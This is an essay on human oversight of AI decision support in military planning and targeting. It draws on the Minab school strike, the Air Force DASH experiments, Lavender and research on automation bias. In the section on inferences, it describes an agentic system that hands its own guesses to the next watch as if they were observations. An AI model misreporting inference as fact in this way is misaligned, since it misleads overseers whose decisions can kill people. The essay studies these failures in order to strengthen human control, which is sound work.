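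Old entries need removing, but facts go out of date at very different rates. An enemy battalion's position may be useless after an hour. Buildings change more slowly, but if 1% of sites change their use each year, nearly 10% of records will be wrong after ten years without a check. A single expiry period would therefore be too long for the battalion or far too short for the building. Withdrawing an old entry is better than deleting it, because someone can then trace which plans relied on it.

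Deception is the hardest part of the job because a deceiver tries to supply the confirmation that a careful person looks for. In 1944 the Allies convinced German intelligence that an army group in south-east England was preparing to land near Calais. They used double agents' reports, fake radio traffic and dummy equipment, which looked like separate sources but were all under Allied control. A German analyst who counted these confirmations would have become more confident without being better informed. He needed to ask whether the enemy could have arranged all of them.

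### Scarce and skewed data

Even without deception, war produces poor data. A headquarters knows its own forces mainly through their reports, and the units in the worst trouble often report least. Suppose ten companies should have 100 soldiers each. Eight report an average strength of 90, while the other two have lost half their soldiers and can't report because they have lost their radios. The average of the reports is 90, but the true average is 82. A system that fills the gaps with the reported average will overstate the strength of the two companies that most need relief.

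Data about the enemy are skewed towards whatever sensors can detect, such as units that move and transmit. A unit that sits under camouflage nets with its radios off does not appear in the record, and the map does not show that anything is missing. Staffs also send drones where they expect to find the enemy, so sightings accumulate there and seem to confirm the expectation, although nobody has looked elsewhere.

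Peacetime exercises produce plenty of data, but they rarely include supply failures and never include combat deaths. A model that learned fuel consumption from exercises may be badly wrong about a unit that spends a week under fire. Data from more exercises would make its estimate more precise but would not correct any such error. Combat data are scarcer, and they can become outdated as the enemy adapts to recently successful tactics.

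Myers reported in November, in *The Army wants its units to use more data* (2026), that many US Army units are also not organised to use the data the Army wants them to use. This is partly because a traditional battalion staff has separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, each with its own records and its own counterparts at the next headquarters. If the supply section learns that a bridge is down, it may be nobody's job to correct the intelligence section's map. Army and industry speakers told Myers that AI might move intelligence more quickly between levels of command. It probably can, but it would move outdated entries just as quickly, to headquarters where fewer people have seen the places they describe.

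### One bad record in fifty

Even a small share of outdated records can make it likely that a long list contains at least one. Suppose 2% of facility records are outdated and a planning system draws 50 records at random. The chance that all 50 are current is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%, so the list has a 64% chance of containing at least one outdated record. To bring that chance below 5%, the share of outdated records would have to fall to about one in a thousand.

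A reviewer who sees only the records cannot tell which one is wrong, because an outdated entry for a barracks looks the same as a current one. Checking a few at random helps little. If the reviewer orders new images of ten of the 50 sites, there is still a 55% chance that at least one of the other 40 records is outdated.

The same effort is far more useful if the reviewer can see when each record was last checked. Suppose that ten of the 50 records have gone unchecked for years and each has an 8% chance of being wrong, while each of the other 40 has a 0.5% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one outdated record is still about 64%. If the reviewer sorts the records by date and checks the oldest ten, that chance falls to 18%.

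These calculations assume that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, for example in a region that no satellite has photographed for years. More lists would then have no errors, but a list with errors would contain several.

Outdated records misled targeting staffs long before they had AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs meant for a Yugoslav arms agency hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, and CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that the databases for checking targets did not contain its correct location.

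### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

President Trump blamed Iran for the school strike on 7 March (The Intercept, 2026). Four days later, news broke that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, and a US official told The Washington Post (2026) that the evidence pointed to an American strike. By early July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings (Associated Press, 2026). Members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In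 October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Most public information about the targeting therefore comes from satellite images and unnamed officials.

The school building was once inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school also had its own website, and according to The Washington Post, it had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. If the target record still listed the building as part of the base, it was about ten years out of date, an estimate based on the images rather than on a date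 in the record.

Several people had a chance to correct the record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the US database of potential targets (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). The preliminary inquiry reportedly traced the error to the DIA's outdated coding of the site (Orenstein, 2026, *When Intelligence Fails*). An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, then created the coordinates from the old data (The New York Times, cited in Human Rights Watch, 2026).

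Those officers may also have had a warning. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, Minab differs from the list of 50 records because the staff were warned that the information was old and went ahead anyway. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept that reliance on outdated imagery was common. Alerts that appear on a large share of targets soon stop helping staff identify the ones to worry about. That may help explain why people bypassed the alerts, though it would not excuse doing so.

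How much blame the reviewers deserve depends partly on those alerts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that the mistake was blameless, because the law of war requires all feasible precautions. Its deputy Middle East director, Michael Page, told TIME (2026) that a decade of visible changes should have clearly indicated that the site was one to avoid. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument, because a new photograph was feasible for a site that had stood in the same place for years, and the duty to check applies even when reviewers have no doubts.

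The delay in finding out what happened may have left other bad records in use. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the first two stages of a damage assessment were complete within a week. The third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Central Command had also restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years and involving several layers. That may be a good reason to delay assigning blame, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a warning about the database.

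Reports of the death toll show how easily a figure loses its source and date. Early Iranian reports gave a total of 168 dead, which the local prosecutor lowered to 156 in April. In July, CNN still cited Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults had been killed, so the old total had become a count of children alone. Airwars is more careful with such figures, basing its minimum estimate on people it can identify by name. It counts someone known only by profession in its upper estimate, because that person may already be among those named.

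### Whether AI contributed

AI's role in the strike is disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications during the war, matched units to targets and generated courses of action. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

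That month, officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that human error was more likely. Semafor's sources also blamed people. These statements were early and anonymous, and some concerned technology that the speakers' own government relied on, so they are not conclusive.

Still, the error can be explained without AI. A ten-year-old record would have misled an officer with a paper map, much as the databases did in 1999. AI could have contributed less directly. A system that proposes targets by the hundred may leave people too little time to re-check them, and an old record can look current when software displays it beside live radar and drone data. The statements from March do not rule out either possibility. AI might also have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new images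 of a site much faster than an analyst. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI is taking a greater role in identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* probably refers to the same hearing. It lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others.

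The witnesses' concern is sound, but time alone would not have corrected the record in Minab. An officer learns little more from studying an outdated entry for an hour than for a minute. Extra time helps only if the officer uses it to get information from outside the record, such as a new photograph or the analyst's note from 2019.

### Inferences that pass for observations

The Minab record was apparently true when someone made it. Agentic systems can also add entries about things nobody observed. In a scenario called "Nothing to declare", Richard and colleagues describe a system that passes its own inferences to the next shift of staff as if they were observations.

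This can happen without any single step looking unreasonable. Suppose that at 02:00 a system loses the radio signals of an enemy tank battalion. It infers that the battalion has moved into a wood to the east, which is 70% likely, but its handover summary reads only "battalion in eastern wood". On the next watch, the system starts from that summary, takes the position as given, and infers that the battalion will attack from the wood, which is 80% likely if the battalion is there. On the third watch, it infers which road the battalion will use, again with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier steps are right. The chance that the whole account is right is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%. The third watch sees a definite line of attack on the map, although nobody has detected a tank since 02:00.

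The system may then treat its own summary as a second source for the battalion's position. Human staffs also make this mistake, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. But a colleague can ask the officer who wrote "battalion in eastern wood" whether anyone saw it. If software has compressed a night's notes into a paragraph and dropped the word "probably", the answer may be lost. Richard and colleagues point out that each output in an agent's chain of steps becomes the next input, so variation that testers have measured for single outputs behaves differently along the chain.

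A partial remedy is to label every entry as observed, reported or inferred, and to link each inference to the observations behind it. If a drone crew later withdraws a sighting, the supplier can then find everything that depended on it. The configurer can help by blocking the system from writing in the fields reserved for observations. Labels protect people only if every summary keeps them, so at each change of watch someone should trace the entries that matter most to the plan back to a sensor or a witness. In the example, this check would lead the third watch back to a lost radio signal.

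### What a data supplier must know

A data supplier has to know how each source got its information. A tower controller who says a runway is open may have looked at it, or may be reading from the same database the supplier wants to check. The supplier must also know how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date, and what the enemy could fake or hide.

The people who supply the data also need to know how the software treats a blank field and whether it keeps the date of observation. They need to know where it stores copies, because a correction in one database may leave the old entry in three others. Their authority matters too, because an analyst who can attach a note to a doubtful target but cannot suspend the record has to rely on somebody else reading the note.

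Nobody can re-check every entry, so suppliers also need to know which ones a plan depends on. In the fictional case, the supplier would have had reason to ask about base C's second runway if he had known that the system could move aircraft there without approval.

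## Reviewing proposed plans

Reviewing a plan means examining it for faults, and approving it means authorising people to carry it out. Different people often do these two jobs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's experiments with planning software, gives an example in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official account by Henley. An air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, but prepares the options for a general. If each relies on the other to check the options, the general may approve a plan that nobody has reviewed.

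Approval records show little about how carefully an operator reviewed a plan. If the software stores only a name and a time, the entry is the same whether the operator studied the plan for ten minutes or two seconds.

### What a reviewer checks

A planning tool can calculate fuel and distances faster than an officer, so a reviewer checking whether a plan is feasible gains little by redoing that arithmetic and more by looking for conditions the tool didn't consider. In an Air Force experiment in July 2025, tools proposed infrared-guided weapons for use in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation that such a weapon needs to find its target, so the strike would probably fail even if the aircraft were in range and the weapon powerful enough. Major General Robert Claude, who gave the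 example, described the tools' errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

Plans also depend on assumptions, some of which are built into the software. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish program that positions a battalion's platoons by simulating thousands of battles. The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy platoons keep to fixed routes however the fighting goes. A top score therefore means that a plan works well against an enemy who doesn't react, so the reviewer has to consider what a real enemy would do once attacked.

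Checking legality includes verifying that a target matches its description in the record. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that this duty applies at every stage, not only to the operator at the end. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky points out that armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't attack everything. He contrasts a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 in a day. With such a system, lack of capacity no longer limits attacks. A reviewer who checks only whether each strike is lawful will approve all 50, so someone also has to judge whether each strike is worth making.

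In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, checking the top-ranked plan against the commander's intent revealed that it left a patrol without relief. Reviewers need the intent at hand to make this check, because a plan may satisfy every setting in the software and still not fit the intent.

When several agents have written parts of a plan, the reviewer must also compare the parts. Richard and colleagues call this problem "Three cooks, one broth". Suppose the supply agent has a battalion refuelling at a crossroads from 05:00 to 07:00, while the strike agent has it in position 20 kilometres further on at 06:00. A reviewer reading one part after the other could easily miss the clash. A program could reveal it by listing where each part puts every unit, hour by hour. Conflicting assumptions are harder to find. One part may depend on the enemy's air defences already being out of action while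 another routes aircraft around them, and the assumptions may not be written down in either part.

Finally, the reviewer has to consider options that the system did not show. The reviewer can sketch a plan before looking at the system's, or run the system again, since its options can differ between runs. A good plan that appears only in the second run shows that the first list was incomplete. If both runs produce the same plans, that is only weak evidence that nothing is missing, because they share the same data and settings.

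### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning tools in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, most from companies the Air Force doesn't name, typically spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools that battle managers then try out.

In the first experiment, in spring 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that machine errors were on a par with human ones. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the staff had already completed one scenario before they got the tools.

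DASH-2, the July 2025 experiment with the infrared weapons, was about choosing the best available weapon for each target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Claude said that the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the tools' plans would work.

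The official figure and Claude's remark can both be true, since the staff made errors too. But the same error rate produces many more bad plans when the software writes thousands. Before a fix, about 70% of one DASH-2 tool's solutions were valid, and at that rate about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be bad. The speed figures also depend on what is counted. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. Breaking Defense divided the time by the number of plans and got 400, which is useful only to someone who wants all the extra plans.

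In DASH-3, in September 2025, officers from the United States, Canada and Britain and AI tools wrote courses of action for a wider range of problems. The officers took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, according to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

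Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and chose problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks and weapons data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations. The human planners had about 20 pages to read beforehand and forgot some of it, while the software retained all of it. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

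The comparison also calls for caution because the 97% is the result for the best tool, whose developers had reformatted the briefing package for it, while the 48% is for the human participants as a group. In addition, the simulation didn't fully include weather, which had caused errors in DASH-2. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of how well officers plan in their own field, but the 97% does show that software can turn clean data into workable drafts.

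In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the forces that could do it, and the third added the support they would need, such as refuelling aircraft. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way, and that early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

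Another DASH followed in July 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes faster decisions but gives no accuracy figures.

Accuracy matters more once tools are linked, because each depends on the one before. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 91% of the time. Over 13 steps, the figure falls to about 67%. A reviewer between steps can stop an error before later tools build on it, though this makes planning slower. If people review only the final plans, they see only plans based on the first tool's recommendations and may never learn which actions that tool left out.

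The results released so far cover the speed, number and quality of plans. They don't include how many of the bad plans the officers noticed, so they can't be used to judge how well the officers reviewed plans.

### More options than anyone can read

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each option, reviewing 6,000 options takes 50 hours. Keeping up with one tool that produces that many in an hour would take 50 reviewers, and 30 seconds is hardly enough time to notice that a weapon won't work in cloud.

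In practice, people look at the top of the list. With 6,000 options for 20 problems, or 300 per problem, a reviewer who reads the top three for each reads 60, which takes half an hour. The ranking software has in effect filtered out the other 99%. According to DefenseScoop, the DASH-2 tools ranked their options by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, so the ranking depended on how the developers had turned that intent into a score.

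Software can also group similar options so that people see different kinds of plan, as the Swedish program does. Ten platoons can be placed in 14 possible positions in about 289 billion ways, if each platoon counts as different. The program simulates around 4,500 of these and groups those with similar positions and results. This gives the reviewer more variety, but every group still assumes that the enemy keeps to his route, so a thousand options from one simulator are much less informative than they seem.

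A reviewer can test the ranking by opening a random sample of low-ranked options. Reviewing 30 takes 15 minutes. If 10% of the low-ranked options should have been ranked higher, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% should have been, the chance is 26%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a ranking that regularly fails to reflect the intent, but it is unlikely to turn up a single excellent plan that the software has missed.

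### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the infrared weapon on a cloudy day. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

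In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer. Automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

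In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

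Cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to accept wrong advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases.

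Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high. The design would give the cadets about 520 easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Keeping one's answer in those rounds does not show aversion to AI advice.

Experiments with more violent decisions have had conflicting results. In two experiments published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, people identified enemies and civilians in simulated drone strikes, and a robot then disagreed with some of their answers at random. Participants changed their answers in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were not soldiers, and they had only briefly shown images to judge from.

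*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, studied Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 people in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

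These results are less contradictory than they look. The cadets could check the advice against the picture, whereas Holbrook's participants had little to check the robot's opinion against. A reviewer with no other source of information is in much the same position and may defer to the system for that reason alone. The Israeli participants were judging strikes with serious consequences. Their study also mainly compared sources, and people can trust a machine less than an intelligence officer and still approve too many of its targets.

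### What has changed since the older studies

In Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets in 2025. The cadets had training that the public lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much people in general have learned.

In the aircraft task, a participant can check one label against one picture in seconds, but an AI planner in 2026 may produce several pages of fluent prose in which one assumption is wrong. Current systems are also right more often than earlier ones, which can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

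Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas reviewers in a headquarters usually see the machine's plan first and may never form a view of their own. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias in a headquarters. They were also much shorter than a watch, lasting minutes rather than hours.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that identified suspected militants during the war in Gaza. It identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on the Schneier on Security page. The passage cites reports that many operators approved the system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

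The Israeli army disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, say the early reports of checks lasting seconds are probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

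The number of targets alone doesn't show how long officers spent checking each one. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Twenty officers working 12 hours a day could do the longer checks in 51 days. Whether the longer checks took place depends on how many officers there were and how they spent their time, which outsiders could learn only from the approval records.

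Longer checks would not have corrected a bad standard. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israeli target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80%. If a score of 80% is accurate, one in five people with that score is the wrong person. An officer who applies this threshold carefully and without automation bias will still approve strikes on the wrong people, and the fault lies with whoever set the threshold. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

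An Israeli legal commentary in *JUSTICE* states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, and lists automation bias among the challenges. A commander can comply with this rule by approving a strike without examining the target. Whether such approval amounts to human control is a separate dispute.

### When a better system makes reviewers worse

Reviewers who catch a smaller share of errors may still let fewer bad plans through if the system produces fewer bad plans. The figures below are invented.

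| | Older system | Better system | Better system, ten times as many plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad plans | 200 | 30 | 300 |
| Share of bad plans that reviewers catch | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Bad plans that pass | 60 | 18 | 180 |

Reviewers stay alert with the older system, where one plan in five is bad. With the better system, about one plan in 33 is bad, and reviewers catch fewer than half of the bad ones. Even so, only 18 bad plans pass review, compared with 60 under the older system. A headquarters would therefore be mistaken to go back to the older system to keep its reviewers alert.

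However, if the reviewers had gone on catching 70% of bad plans, only nine of the better system's would have passed review, instead of 18. Those 18 may also be worse than the earlier 60, because a better system tends to eliminate simple errors first. Later versions of the DASH-2 tools, for instance, can easily take cloud into account once someone has pointed it out. The remaining errors are more likely to be ones that neither developers nor reviewers had thought of.

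The last column shows why speed matters. If the better system leads a headquarters to submit ten times as many plans, 180 bad ones pass, three times as many as with the older system, even though the failure rate per plan is lower. For strikes, the total number of wrong decisions matters at least as much as the rate.

### Rejection rates and seeded errors

Richard and colleagues want the rejection rate recorded, but it is hard to interpret without the reasons. As their scenario "When approval becomes a rubber stamp" explains, approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so a fall in rejections from 20% to 3% could have either cause.

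Two reviewers with the same rejection rate can also differ greatly in how many bad plans they catch. Suppose each sees the same 1,000 plans, of which 30 are bad, and each rejects 30. The first rejects 27 bad plans and three good ones, while the second rejects six bad plans and 24 good ones. Three bad plans get past the first reviewer and 24 get past the second. To tell the reviewers apart, someone has to check their reasons and have a specialist re-examine a sample of the plans, including some they approved. Rejecting good plans also matters, because the force may lose time or settle for a worse plan.

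Seeded errors are a more direct test. A supervisor mixes plans containing known errors with the real ones and counts how many of those errors the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, though with so few seeds the true rate could be from about 50% to 90%. If the same reviewer found 12 real errors, the plans probably contained about 16, and the reviewer missed about four.

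This calculation works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the seeded plans send tanks across a lake, reviewers will score well and may still miss the infrared weapon. The best seeds are probably errors from the system's own past plans. Reviewers who know about the seeding may also pay more attention, which is useful as long as the seeding continues.

The danger is that someone carries out a seeded plan, so a separate program has to mark each one and block it from becoming an order, whatever the reviewer decides. Seeding is safest in an exercise, but results from a quiet exercise may overstate how well reviewers will perform in combat. An exercise with the same number of plans per hour as a real operation would give a better estimate.

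### What a reviewer must know

A reviewer needs to know roughly what a good answer looks like before seeing the system's answer. Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, that people still have fairly good intuition about the results when AI is used narrowly. He suggested that, up to some level of complexity, a person can still relate a system's outputs to its inputs. Beyond that level, a reviewer can do little more than judge whether a plan sounds plausible.

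Plans that combine several military services can quickly exceed what one reviewer is able to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that the tools made him think of space and naval options he wouldn't otherwise have considered, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He therefore most needed the software's help with the options he was least able to check. A reviewer in this position should pass that part of the plan to someone who knows the system involved.

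The reviewer must also know what the software leaves out, how it ranks options and how old its data are. An explanation of the ranking can help, but some explanations make a wrong plan more convincing. A practical habit is to write down, before opening the list, what the plan must achieve and what would make it fail. In the twelve-fighter case, a note reading "keep the patrol over the strait until midnight" would have been enough to rule out the top-ranked plan.

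Reviewers need the time and authority to reject a plan, and they need to know what happens when they do. They will tend to approve a doubtful plan if the only alternative is no plan, so it helps to have a second option that someone has already examined.

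## Monitoring execution

Unlike a proposal under review, an operation changes while the monitor watches it, so she has to decide when to look as well as what to look for. In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, the plan to land six aircraft at base C was sound when the reviewer approved it, but at 14:31 a burst tyre made it unworkable, which nobody could have learned by rereading the plan.

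A review also ends in a decision, but an operator monitoring execution may finish a watch without making one. If she makes none, the log looks the same whether she checked everything or nothing.

### The operation and the system

A monitor needs to watch both the operation (the units, the enemy and the weather) and the system that helps to run it, including its data, its settings and the reasons for its latest changes. Either can appear normal while the other is failing. At base C, the software was running normally and its timeline showed four aircraft about to land, but the aircraft were circling.

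Execution can look normal while the system is working from outdated reports. Suppose a control system sends fuel trucks to three battalions according to the stocks they report. At 06:00 one battalion's reports stop arriving, and the software keeps using the last figure, which showed a full stock. All morning the trucks run on time and nobody is short of fuel. The battalion advances at noon, and by evening its tanks have run out of fuel. A monitor who watched only the trucks would have had no warning, but checking the age of the reports would have given them six hours to find the fault before the advance.

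One team in OFFSET, DARPA's programme to test swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns, split this work between two people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists a swarm operator, who maintained situation awareness and reported to the commander, and a "swarm health engineer". Where one person does both jobs, she needs at least one view of the operation that doesn't come from the system. In the case of the fighters, the radar picture was useful because it didn't depend on the record that listed the second runway as open.

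### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than it needs, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They concluded that complacency overlaps with automation bias and that attention is central to both.

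Checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible. Suppose an operator checks a routing system every five minutes, and each check delays her other work. If the system develops a fault once in 20 hours, she makes 240 checks for each fault, and with a better version that develops one once in 200 hours, she makes 2,400. Most people would start to check less often.

A rare fault leaves no more time to correct it than a common one. If an operator has a ten-minute window to intervene and can act at once, checking every five minutes catches every fault, but checking every 30 minutes catches only a third of them. Over 200 hours, an older version of the system might have ten faults, and an operator who checked it every five minutes would catch them all. A more reliable version might have only one fault in that time, but if she therefore checks every 30 minutes, she will probably miss it. The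 improvement would then have made the operation slightly less safe, although everyone involved behaved reasonably.

Newer research supports the same conclusion. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness and slowed recovery after a failure. The laboratory evidence may understate the problem, because experimenters need faults to occur often enough to measure. A participant who sees several faults in an hour has more reason to stay alert than an officer who has seen none in a month.

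One remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the evidence that this prevents complacency as well established, and reproduces the effect in a computer model of how people perform when working with automation. A headquarters could have an officer assign supply convoys by hand for a short period in each watch. This would slow the work somewhat, so it is best done in quiet periods, when attention is also most likely to wander. Another remedy, recommended in a presentation on a NASA website, is to make the automation's workings more visible.

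### How many units one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots or other units that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long the operator spends dealing with it. A common version of the estimate uses two averages. Neglect time is how long a unit performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back on course:

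fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a unit can run alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others while it runs. Adding the unit itself (the "plus one") gives an estimate of six.

This estimate leaves out the time a unit may have to wait while the operator notices that it needs help and works out what it has been doing. If waiting adds one minute to each interaction, the estimate falls to 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4.3 units. If the battle then speeds up and halves the neglect time to five minutes, it falls to about 2.7, down from the original six.

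Waiting can have a larger effect than in this example. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated an operator supervising identical, independent drones. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness and had to regain it. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions.

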